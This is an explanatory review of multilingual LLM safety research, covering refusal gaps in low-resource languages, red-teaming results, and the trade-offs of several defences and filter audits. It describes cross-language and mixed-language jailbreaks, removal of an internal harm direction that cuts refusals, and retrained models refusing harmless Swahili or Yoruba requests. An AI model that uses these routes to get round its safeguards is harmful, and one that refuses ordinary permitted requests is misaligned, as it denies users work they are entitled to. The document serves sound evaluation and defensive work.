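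Correct translations can also change how threatening a prompt seems. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12. A request for someone's US Social Security number, for example, may mean little in a country that has no such number.

Some of MultiJail's English prompts are flawed too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Some tests might count a helpful answer to such a question as unsafe, even though there is nothing wrong with giving one.

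### Lower refusal rates in small open models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a much larger gap between languages. They used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, to 23 languages. They tested three models that anyone can download, all small by current standards. The table gives the percentage of the 572 harmful prompts in each language that each model refused.

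| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Amharic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 4.4 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 29.0 |

The low-resource group consists of Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. Swahili and Yoruba use Latin letters, but the models didn't consistently refuse more often in them than in the four languages with their own scripts. Refusal rates also varied within the high-resource group. Llama refused 92.7% of the harmful prompts in English but only 57.0% in Japanese.

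These results could mean that the model fails to detect that an Amharic request is harmful, or that it detects the harm in some form and answers anyway. Aziz and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out which.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from "harmless" to "harmful". If h(x) is the list for a new prompt x, its harmfulness score is:

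s(x) = h(x) · v

They then scored prompts in the other languages. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in several languages where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in English or French, so fewer reached the range in which the model normally refuses.

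The direction also affects whether the models refuse. With it removed from the middle layers, Qwen refused almost no harmful prompts in high-resource languages, and the other two models refused fewer than 15%. Adding it while a model processed prompts in low-resource languages brought back many of the refusals.

This is good evidence that the models hadn't simply failed to detect the harm. But a weak signal may not explain every failure, because the models, especially Qwen, still didn't refuse some prompts after the researchers strengthened the signal. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the score may partly reflect topic or style. Nobody has shown that larger commercial models fail in the same way.

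When a model refuses 44% of harmful prompts, some of the other 56% of replies may be confused or useless rather than harmful. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it seems not to have distinguished between them, and we can't tell from the refusal rate alone how many of its answers would have helped anyone do harm. Aziz and colleagues also cut off each reply after 128 tokens, which is only 13 to 21 words of Amharic with most tokenizers, so the judge may have missed refusals that came later in a reply.

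### Low rates from models that don't understand

In October 2026, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues measured understanding directly in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful English prompts for Nigerian settings, including false claims about elections and stereotypes about ethnic groups. They then translated the prompts into both languages and tested six models. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 replies per model and language.

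| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |

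Qwen3 understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%, so its rate of harmful replies, the lowest of any model at 1%, may reflect poor comprehension rather than safety. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Qwen3 understood most prompts and gave harmful replies about twice as often as in English. If a later version understands Yoruba better, its rate of harmful replies there could rise too.

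GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba but refused only 1% of the prompts in it, compared with 47% in English, so its harmful replies rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini's rate of harmful replies was 13% in English and 6% in Yoruba, a difference that could easily be chance with 120 replies per language. Its low rate in Yoruba does reflect safer behavior, because it understood nearly everything and refused 55% of the prompts.

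The understanding scores aren't perfect. The raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47%, so they probably marked many of its refusals as failures to understand, although they don't seem to have done this for Gemini. Mislabeled refusals can't explain the low Yoruba scores of Qwen3, Aya and the two Llama models, because those models almost never refused in Yoruba.

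Llama 3.1 8B has another odd result in Yoruba, where its harmful replies (11%) outnumber the prompts it understood (8%). Anyanwu and colleagues saw it repeat prompts word for word, and a repeated slur might count as harmful even if the model didn't understand it.

### One model, three different results

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a third recent test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small check in which the model answered 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. None of its English answers were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages were (9.3%), ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

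| Test | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | 93% | 21% | – | – |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | – | – | 0% | 7–11% |

Llama is either much safer or much less safe in English than in Yoruba, depending on the test. The tests differ mostly in English, where the rate of harmful responses is 0% in one and 34% in another. Many PolyRefuse prompts are blunt requests for help with crimes, which safety training covers well. The Nigerian prompts include stereotypes and political rumors, which the models refused less often. Both tests that measured harm in Yoruba found rates of around 10%, and Llama's poor understanding of Yoruba may have kept the rates that low.

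*A Translational Note* compares its 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and attributes the difference to two more years of safety training. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two figures come from different models and prompts, and the 79% pools four languages while the 9.3% is an average over five.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models, most of which had low unsafe rates in every language, while Aziz and colleagues tested small open ones. Size alone doesn't determine how safe a model is. Gemma refused more than twice as many low-resource prompts as Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large. The 70B version of Llama gave more harmful replies in Yoruba than the 8B version, apparently because its comprehension was better.

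Automatic judges add further uncertainty. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human raters on 185 replies, and both judges agreed with the humans more often about refusals than about unsafe compliance. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 regrade some of their responses, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, a change at least as large as many of the gaps between languages in their study. The judge in *A Translational Note* was a very small guard model, which may have missed unsafe answers in languages it handles badly.

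Nearly all of these tests also use translated sentences in a single language, but many people mix languages when they write. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 complied with up to 40% of mixed-language harmful prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that the way languages are mixed can also affect whether a model refuses. They compared two versions of English requests, each with a different part translated into Spanish. The refusal rates for the two versions differed by 13.7 percentage points in Mistral Small 4, one of four models tested, and by less than two points in GPT-5.4 mini. A test that uses only fully translated sentences could therefore miss a weakness that affects ordinary mixed-language messages.

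### Results from governments and developers

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. Nine AI safety institutes and government offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, ran the test.

The test used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the replies and people checked them, with Kenya's team responsible for Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. That is about as large as many gaps between languages in other studies, so an operator who serves Kiswahili speakers may gain more from choosing the right model than from any filter.

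In several languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A judge that checks only for refusal wording could count such a reply as safe. Made-up or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so low rates of harm in those languages may again be partly due to poor understanding.

Both models are now old, as are most of those in the other studies. Developers' reports, called system cards, cover newer models, but their headline results often give only one overall figure or judgment. For example, the summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests but doesn't separate them by language. Like a combined false positive rate, a combined unsafe rate can hide a bad result in one language.

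## Closing the gap without shutting languages out

An operator whose model gives more unsafe answers in some languages than in English can refuse to serve those languages, translate messages before checking them, retrain the model, or add a check that works across languages. Researchers have measured how several of these remedies affect unsafe answers, but less often how they affect people who write harmless messages in those languages.

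### Blocking unsupported languages

The simplest rule is to accept only languages in which the operator has tested its safeguards. Software must then identify the language of each message. Many language identifiers break the text into short character sequences. The Swahili greeting *habari*, for example, contains "hab", "aba", "bar" and "ari". A classifier trained on how often such sequences occur in different languages assigns each of those languages a probability, and the most probable language becomes the label. The operator can also reject messages whose highest probability is low.

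This works well for long messages in major languages, but several kinds of text cause errors:

- Short messages contain little evidence. *Pole* means "sorry" in Swahili and "field" in Polish, and it is also an English word.
- A single label can't describe code-switched text. "Naweza kupata refund ya order yangu?" ("Can I get a refund for my order?") is Swahili with two English words, and neither language may reach the required probability.
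- An identifier can only choose among the languages it knows. The standard model of fastText, a widely used tool, has 176 labels but none for Hausa, Igbo or Zulu, so a Hausa message gets the label of some other language.
- Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so similar that a rule accepting only one of them would accept or reject many sentences almost at random.

Excluding a language would do most of its harm even if the filter identified languages perfectly, because the filter would still block every legitimate message in that language, a false positive rate of 100%. People who know a supported language can switch to it, but everyone else loses the service.

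Providers' lists of supported languages vary widely. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama Guard 4 lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In its documentation, Microsoft has listed eight languages in which it trained and tested Azure AI Content Safety (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and said that quality may vary in others. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, according to its 2025 technical report.

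An operator that accepted only the languages on Meta's or Microsoft's list would shut out Russian and Arabic speakers. These lists show which languages a provider has tested or claims to support, and aren't instructions to block the rest. Even with a long list, a guard may work better in some of the listed languages than in others.

Blocking languages improves safety only if the model is safer in the languages still allowed, which varies by model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on 200 harmful English requests and on versions in 59 other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the original English requests and to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones, so an English-only rule would have restricted it to the language in which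 it was less safe.

Deliberate attackers can also write in English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages, with and without prompts designed to defeat safety training. Without these prompts, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of harmful requests in Telugu and 11.5% in English. With one of them, the rates were 58% and 99%. With the same prompt, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 82% of requests in Bengali and 15% in English. Blocking Bengali would have helped in that case, but no single language was the weak point for every model and attack.

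### Translating into English before checking

Translating first lets an operator use a good English guard for other languages. Suppose someone writes in Swahili, "Nahitaji dawa ya kuua mende" ("I need something to kill cockroaches"):

1. An identifier labels the message as Swahili.
2. A translation system converts it to English.
3. An English guard model checks the translation.
4. If the translation passes, the chatbot receives the original Swahili.

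In Swahili, *dawa* can mean a medicine or a chemical, and *mende* means cockroach. Mende is also the name of a people in Sierra Leone. If the translation system mistakes *mende* for that name, the guard receives "I need medicine to kill Mende" and may flag a threat against an ethnic group. The user would then get a refusal over a household pest and never see the translation that caused it.

A mistranslation can also let a harmful request through. *Dawa za kulevya* means illegal drugs. If the translation drops *za kulevya* ("intoxicating"), a question about where to sell them becomes a question about selling medicine. The guard passes the translation, and the chatbot may answer the original question.

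Some services also send the translation to the chatbot and translate its reply back. The guard and the chatbot then receive the same text, but a mistranslation affects both the check and the answer. In either design, the software must first identify the language, so messages that are short or mix languages remain difficult.

There is little evidence on how well translating requests before classifying them works. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, *Translate, Then Detect*, in which this method detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers that worked on the original. The result may not carry over to chatbot requests, because an insult is often recognizable even in a rough translation, while a single noun can determine whether a request is dangerous. There seem to be no figures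 for chatbot requests that count false flags and misses separately for each language.

### Training on templates in 44 languages

Retraining changes the model itself, so the service needs no identifier or translator when someone sends a message. It does need harmful prompts in many languages, and language models often refuse to translate such prompts. In their October 2026 paper, Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this problem with templates:

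1. A language model replaces the phrases that make an English prompt harmful with labelled blanks.
2. It translates the remaining template, which is no longer harmful.
3. It fills the blanks in the target language, sometimes with harmful terms and sometimes with harmless ones. Some versions use local groups, institutions or events.
4. A separate model checks the results.

For example, the template "How do I get [item] past security?" could produce one question about a weapon and another about a birthday cake. A model trained only on the weapon question might learn to refuse any question about security.

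The team expanded 2,000 English prompts into 44 languages and used them to train several small open models, including Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned first from example answers, and then from pairs of answers in which one was better, a method called direct preference optimization. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs trained the model to answer a harmless request instead of refusing it.

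The test used 200 other harmful prompts in 60 languages, including 16 absent from training. The table shows the attack success rate (the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer) before and after both stages of training. An asterisk marks languages absent from training.

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 → 0.9 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 9.9 → 0.2 |
| Russian | 8.5 → 1.1 | 16.0 → 1.6 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
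| Persian | 8.5 → 0.5 | 31.7 → 2.0 | 16.3 → 1.8 |
| Hindi | 6.6 → 1.3 | 25.0 → 8.2 | 20.7 → 1.8 |
| Amharic | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 |
| Swahili | 13.9 → 1.4 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 16.8 → 2.6 |
| Yoruba | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 |
| Urdu* | 7.6 → 1.3 | 25.8 → 5.2 | 22.8 → 1.5 |
| Hausa* | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| Zulu* | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |
| Average, 43 trained languages except English | 10.2 → 1.1 | 24.3 → 2.8 | 16.0 → 2.0 |
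| Average, 16 untrained languages | 11.0 → 2.3 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

After training, the models were on average nearly as safe in the 16 untrained languages as in the 44 training languages, so they had learned more than to refuse in each language separately. But Apertus barely improved in Zulu, and Olmo became four times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Amharic, a training language. Olmo may have understood little Amharic before the training, but the study didn't test this.

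The next table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused. These requests use the same templates with harmless terms in the blanks.

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 6.4 → 5.8 |
| Russian | 13.8 → 3.8 | 11.0 → 16.8 | 10.0 → 2.5 |
| Persian | 11.8 → 7.2 | 2.2 → 23.4 | 5.9 → 5.5 |
| Hindi | 17.1 → 9.1 | 2.6 → 12.2 | 1.7 → 5.8 |
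| Amharic | 0.0 → 4.3 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 4.5 |
| Swahili | 7.1 → 10.5 | 0.3 → 45.1 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
| Yoruba | 0.0 → 27.3 | 0.6 → 9.7 | 0.0 → 14.7 |
| Urdu* | 16.0 → 9.9 | 1.2 → 17.4 | 2.7 → 13.3 |
| Hausa* | 3.8 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 13.7 | 10.4 → 7.7 |
| Zulu* | 3.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 10.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Average, all 60 languages | 10.3 → 6.3 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 |

Olmo's refusals hardly changed in English but rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili. A developer who tested for over-refusal only in English would have missed the increase. Apertus went from refusing no harmless requests in Yoruba to refusing more than a quarter, so part of its safety gain in that language probably came from refusing anything that sounded sensitive.

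These refusal rates are uncertain. When safety professionals checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The check covered 11 languages, none of them African or South Asian. After training, each model had at least one language with fewer than 30 replies that the judge could score, so a single zero in the table is weak evidence.

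The models also got worse at mathematics, which affects users in every language. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 12 points for Apertus, 7 for Olmo and 16 for Llama.

In a twelve-language comparison, prompts with local names produced unsafe answers about as often as prompts with generic terms, but often to different requests. A developer who only translates test prompts, without adding local names, will therefore miss some failures.

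Switching models may help more than retraining one. Without this training, Qwen3.5 27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated requests and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones, though it refused 17% of the harmless requests in a second set of prompts. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers at the same rate but refused 32% of the harmless requests in the first set and 45% in the second.

### Changing only the parts linked to refusal

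Full retraining can affect abilities unrelated to safety, so Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that matter most for refusals. They found artificial neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of harmful prompts but not to ordinary answers, then traced connections between such neurons in neighboring layers. They compared the connections for English with those for other languages and called the overlap "shared safety pathways."

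Researchers tested whether the overlap matters by replacing the activity of these neurons with its average on harmless prompts. In Qwen3 8B, attack success across languages other than English rose from 33% to 92%. The same change to an equal number of randomly chosen pathways had almost no effect.

The researchers then trained only the parameters associated with the English safety pathways, less than 1% of each model, on harmful prompts and refusals in English and other languages. On the MultiJail test set, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. Gemma 2 9B also became safer in languages left out of this training. When the researchers left out one of five languages at a time, the attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average, though only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

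The gains can't be compared directly with those from templates. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail on Llama 3.1 8B before any extra training and measured an average attack success rate of only 4.3% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The two teams used different AI judges, which may account for much of the difference.

The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. Miao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of English prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. On MMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, no model refused more than 0.6%. But exam questions rarely sound dangerous, and the results aren't broken down by language, so a rise in refusals like Olmo's in Swahili could have gone unnoticed.

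Aziz and colleagues found that small models often represent the harm in prompts written in low-resource languages without refusing them. They propose a correction that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier examines the model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the software strengthens the internal signal for harm. Otherwise, it removes that signal.

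One correction adjusts the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. Before the correction, the models' average refusal rate in low-resource languages was 34 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The correction raised this difference to 54.5 points. Two earlier methods, given the same examples, reached 33.6 and 6.8 points. An operator can use this correction, or train individual pathways, only with access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't provide.

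### Comparing messages with known attacks

An operator without that access can put a filter in front of the model. Alanova and colleagues built one from a "codebook" of 13,811 English attack prompts. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes both the codebook and each incoming message. If f(x) is the list for message x, C is the set of lists for the codebook, and every list is scaled to length 1, the score is:

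s(x) = max f(x) · c, for all c in C

The filter scores each message by its similarity to the closest known attack and blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. A good multilingual embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar numbers, so the filter doesn't have to identify the message's language or translate the message.

The team tested the filter on English prompts and on Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations. On prompts that follow standard attack templates, the AUROC was 0.99 in English. For the translations, one table in the paper lists 0.85 to 0.88 and another lists 0.98 to 0.99. The higher figures fit the filter's high recall better. On two more varied sets of harmful prompts, the AUROC was roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

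An AUC of 0.65 averages performance over all possible thresholds, but a chat service can only use thresholds that flag few legitimate messages. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the filter caught 79% to 92% of the template attacks but only 3% to 6% of the attacks in the most varied set. If 100 of 10,000 messages were attacks, it would flag about 99 harmless messages and catch about 80 to 90 attacks if they were template attacks, or three to six if they were from the varied set.

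The study also reports that the filter reduced successful attacks by 96% on a second set of templated prompts, but it gives no false positive rate for that result. The published counts imply that in one of these tests only eight of 500 Russian attack prompts got past the filter. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would have caught just 22% of them and let about 390 through, so the threshold must have been much lower than the one that gives that rate. In a separate test on the same set, a filter that caught 98% of English attacks also flagged 80% of harmless English prompts.

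In that separate test, the filter flagged 29% to 55% of the harmless translations, fewer than in English, probably because harmless English text resembles an English codebook more closely. A single threshold can therefore cause more false positives in English and more misses in Arabic. Enlarging the codebook doesn't solve this, because the score depends on the closest match. A new entry can raise a message's score but never lower it, so a larger codebook catches more attacks and also flags more harmless messages.

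The choice of embedding model matters too. At a false positive rate of 1%, one model caught 24% of the English attacks in this set but only 5% of the Chinese versions produced by a small translation system. Another model caught 26% of the English attacks and 22% of the Chinese versions. The study included no low-resource languages. All its harmless non-English messages were machine translations, so it can't show how often the filter would block ordinary messages from Arabic or Russian speakers.

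### Checking the answer

A service can also check what the model has written. Atil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The first, self-verification, uses a prompt that tells the model to judge its own answer. The table gives the percentage of plain harmful requests that got an unsafe answer before and after adding this prompt. The "after" figures are calculated from the study's reported percentage changes.

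| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 0.5 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 → 6.5 | 13.5 → 4.5 | 38.0 → 29.5 | 33.0 → 17.0 | 49.5 → 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 → 11.5 | 19.0 → 24.0 | 54.0 → 59.5 | 45.0 → 30.0 | 50.0 → 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 → 8.0 | 7.5 → 4.5 | 15.5 → 4.0 | 39.5 → 31.0 | 35.5 → 21.5 |

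Self-verification nearly eliminated unsafe answers from GPT-4o, but it made Llama 8B less safe in English, Arabic and Bengali, perhaps because smaller models follow the extra instructions less reliably. It also left large gaps between languages in the three open models. Native speakers confirmed that the AI judge was fairly accurate in nine of the ten languages, but the study didn't check this for Swahili.

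The second method is a separate classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe. The team trained classifiers on answers from Qwen2.5 7B and tested them on other models. For plain requests, the best version caught 89% of the unsafe answers, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. It did better on answers to the attack prompts.

The study used only harmful requests, so how either method affects legitimate users is unknown. A safe answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize refusals. It could then flag a detailed, helpful answer to an ordinary Telugu question because the answer doesn't look like a refusal.

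### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Measured gain | Measured cost | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking languages | None, and some models are less safe in English | None, but by definition it excludes everyone who writes in a blocked language | Identification errors on real messages, by language |
| Translating before checking | Better detection of toxic text than with multilingual classifiers, in one study | None | False flags and misses on chatbot requests, by language |
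| Template training | Average attack success fell from 10–22% to 1–3% | Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%; mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points | Native speakers' checks of harmless prompts in African and South Asian languages |
| Training shared pathways | Llama's attack success in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 5.7% | Qwen3's refusals of harmless English prompts rose from 1.6% to 5.6% | Refusals of sensitive but harmless requests in other languages |
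| Correcting internal signals | The difference between harmful and harmless refusals rose from 34 to 54.5 points | Included in the same measure | Tests on larger models |
| Codebook matching | 79–92% of template attacks caught, but 3–6% in the most varied set | About 1% of harmless test prompts flagged at that setting | Low-resource languages and messages by native writers |
| Self-verification | Almost no unsafe answers from GPT-4o | More unsafe answers from some small models | Effect on harmless requests |
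| Answer classifier | 89% of bad answers to plain requests caught | 45% of flagged answers were acceptable | False positives on ordinary helpful answers |

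## Auditing a filter language by language and choosing its response

Published tests rarely show how a filter treats harmless messages in a particular language, so an operator has to measure this on its own service. To audit the filter, the operator lists the languages its users write in, collects real user messages in each, has speakers of those languages label them, and runs every stage of the filter on them. The results help the operator decide what should happen to a flagged message.

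### Collecting the messages people actually write

The audit starts with a random sample of incoming messages, taken before any filter acts on them, because a sample of accepted messages would leave out the ones the filter blocks. Software can suggest a language for each message, but speakers should check the labels, especially on short or mixed messages. The labels should also separate varieties of a language and ways of writing it, because a filter can treat Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters and Hindi mixed with English very differently, as it can Moroccan and Standard Arabic.

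Messages whose language the software can't identify need their own group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) kept such a group in its audit of MTikGuard, a classifier that looks for TikTok videos harmful to children. Of the 790 test clips, 482 were in Vietnamese and 234 in English, and the software couldn't confidently assign a language to the other 74. Dropping those 74 could have hidden a problem, because a classifier may treat text in an unrecognized language differently.

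For each group, the operator needs natural text, including slang, product names and typing errors. Translated English sentences are useful for comparing answers to the same question, but a translator rarely produces a misplaced non-joiner or a Latin c in a Russian word. The audit should store messages exactly as they arrived, since copying them through a spreadsheet or web form can change their code points. The messages should come from many writers, because 300 messages from five people mostly show how those five people type.

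If a filter has blocked a language for years, few people who speak that language may still use the service. The operator can then ask speakers elsewhere to donate ordinary messages, with personal details removed.

Speakers of the right dialect then label each text as legitimate or not, without seeing how the filter classified it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Even these annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as hate speech. A text that divides native speakers is a poor candidate for automatic blocking, so the audit should record disagreements instead of just the majority view. For code-switched requests, Zhou and colleagues also recommend recording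 which part is in which language.

A random sample contains too few attacks to measure recall. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, so 300 random tweets would include roughly one. The operator therefore needs a separate set of attacks in each language, taken from past incidents or written by speakers. If it disguises the attacks, it should disguise some legitimate texts the same way, as in the two-sided test, to check that the filter isn't just flagging the disguise.

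### Running each stage separately

A filter's final verdicts don't show which stage caused an error, and there may be too few of them to compare languages. MTikGuard wrongly flagged 14 of 142 harmless Vietnamese clips (9.9%), 4 of 46 English ones (8.7%) and 2 of 12 in the unidentified group (16.7%). The 95% interval for the last figure is 5% to 45%, and Subasi and Chudziak found no significant difference between any of the groups.

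Subasi and Chudziak did find a difference earlier in the process, where they could use all 790 clips. MTikGuard processes only the first 64 tokens of a clip's speech and on-screen text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the median English clip. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They didn't test whether a higher limit would change any decisions, so the lost text is a possible cause of errors but doesn't prove that Vietnamese speakers were worse off.

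For a text filter, the operator can record these results at each stage:

- **Character cleaning:** how many legitimate texts change, and which characters the filter replaces or deletes.
- **Script and invisible-character rules:** how many legitimate texts each rule flags.
- **Perplexity and length rules:** how many legitimate texts they flag or cut short.
- **Guard model:** false positives and recall.
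- **Chatbot:** refusals, unsafe answers and off-target answers, with speakers checking whether it understood the request.

An audit should run each filter stage on the original text as well as on the previous stage's output. Otherwise an operator might blame a mixed-script rule for flagging Russian words that became mixed only after folding replaced some of their Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes.

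Auditors also need to count false positives separately for each rule within a stage. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tested a payment-agent scanner and found that its false positives came mainly from three patterns, with two texts each: Hebrew imperatives, payment verbs near program code, and numbered steps in tutorials. Each pattern needs a different fix, and a combined false-positive rate would not have revealed any of them.

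A guard model may also learn to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard with training data designed to remove this shortcut. A simple test is to score the same harmless Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin, since people write Serbian in both. If the Cyrillic versions consistently score higher, the script must be the cause, because the words are the same.

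The table shows invented example results for English and an unnamed language X. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method that works fairly well with small counts.

| Measure | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate texts flagged | 2 of 400 (0.1–1.8%) | 16 of 400 (2.5–6.4%) |
| Attacks caught | 80 of 100 (71–87%) | 80 of 100 (71–87%) |
| Legitimate texts altered | 4 of 400 (0.4–2.5%) | 140 of 400 (30–40%) |
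| Off-target answers, filter off | 8 of 400 (1.0–3.9%) | 60 of 400 (12–19%) |

An audit of 40 languages on these four measures produces 160 results. If the operator tests each at the 5% level, about eight will look significant by chance even if the filter treats every language alike. The Holm correction, which Subasi and Chudziak used, limits these false positives by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

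### What the overall rate hides

Suppose that a service receives a million messages a day, that 1% of them are in language X, and that 0.1% of the messages in each language are attacks. The filter catches 80% of attacks in every language. Its false positive rate is 4% in X and 0.5% in other languages.

| Per day | Other languages | Language X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
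| Attacks | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attacks caught | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Legitimate messages flagged | 4,945 | 400 | 5,345 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 4% | 0.54% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 2% | 13% |

The overall rate of 0.54% doesn't show a problem. If the operator lowered X's rate to 0.5% as well, the overall rate would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for random daily variation.

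If errors occur independently, someone who sends ten legitimate messages a day in X has a 34% chance of at least one false flag each day, compared with 5% for someone writing in another language. The filter flags 50 harmless messages in X for every attack it catches, but only about six in other languages.

### How many texts an audit needs

If an auditor runs 300 legitimate texts through a filter and it flags none, the true false positive rate may still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit for this situation, which also arises when a small drug trial shows no side effects. With n texts and 95% confidence, it is:

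upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 texts the limit is 0.99%, so the result rules out a rate of 4% but can't distinguish 0.2% from 0.8%.

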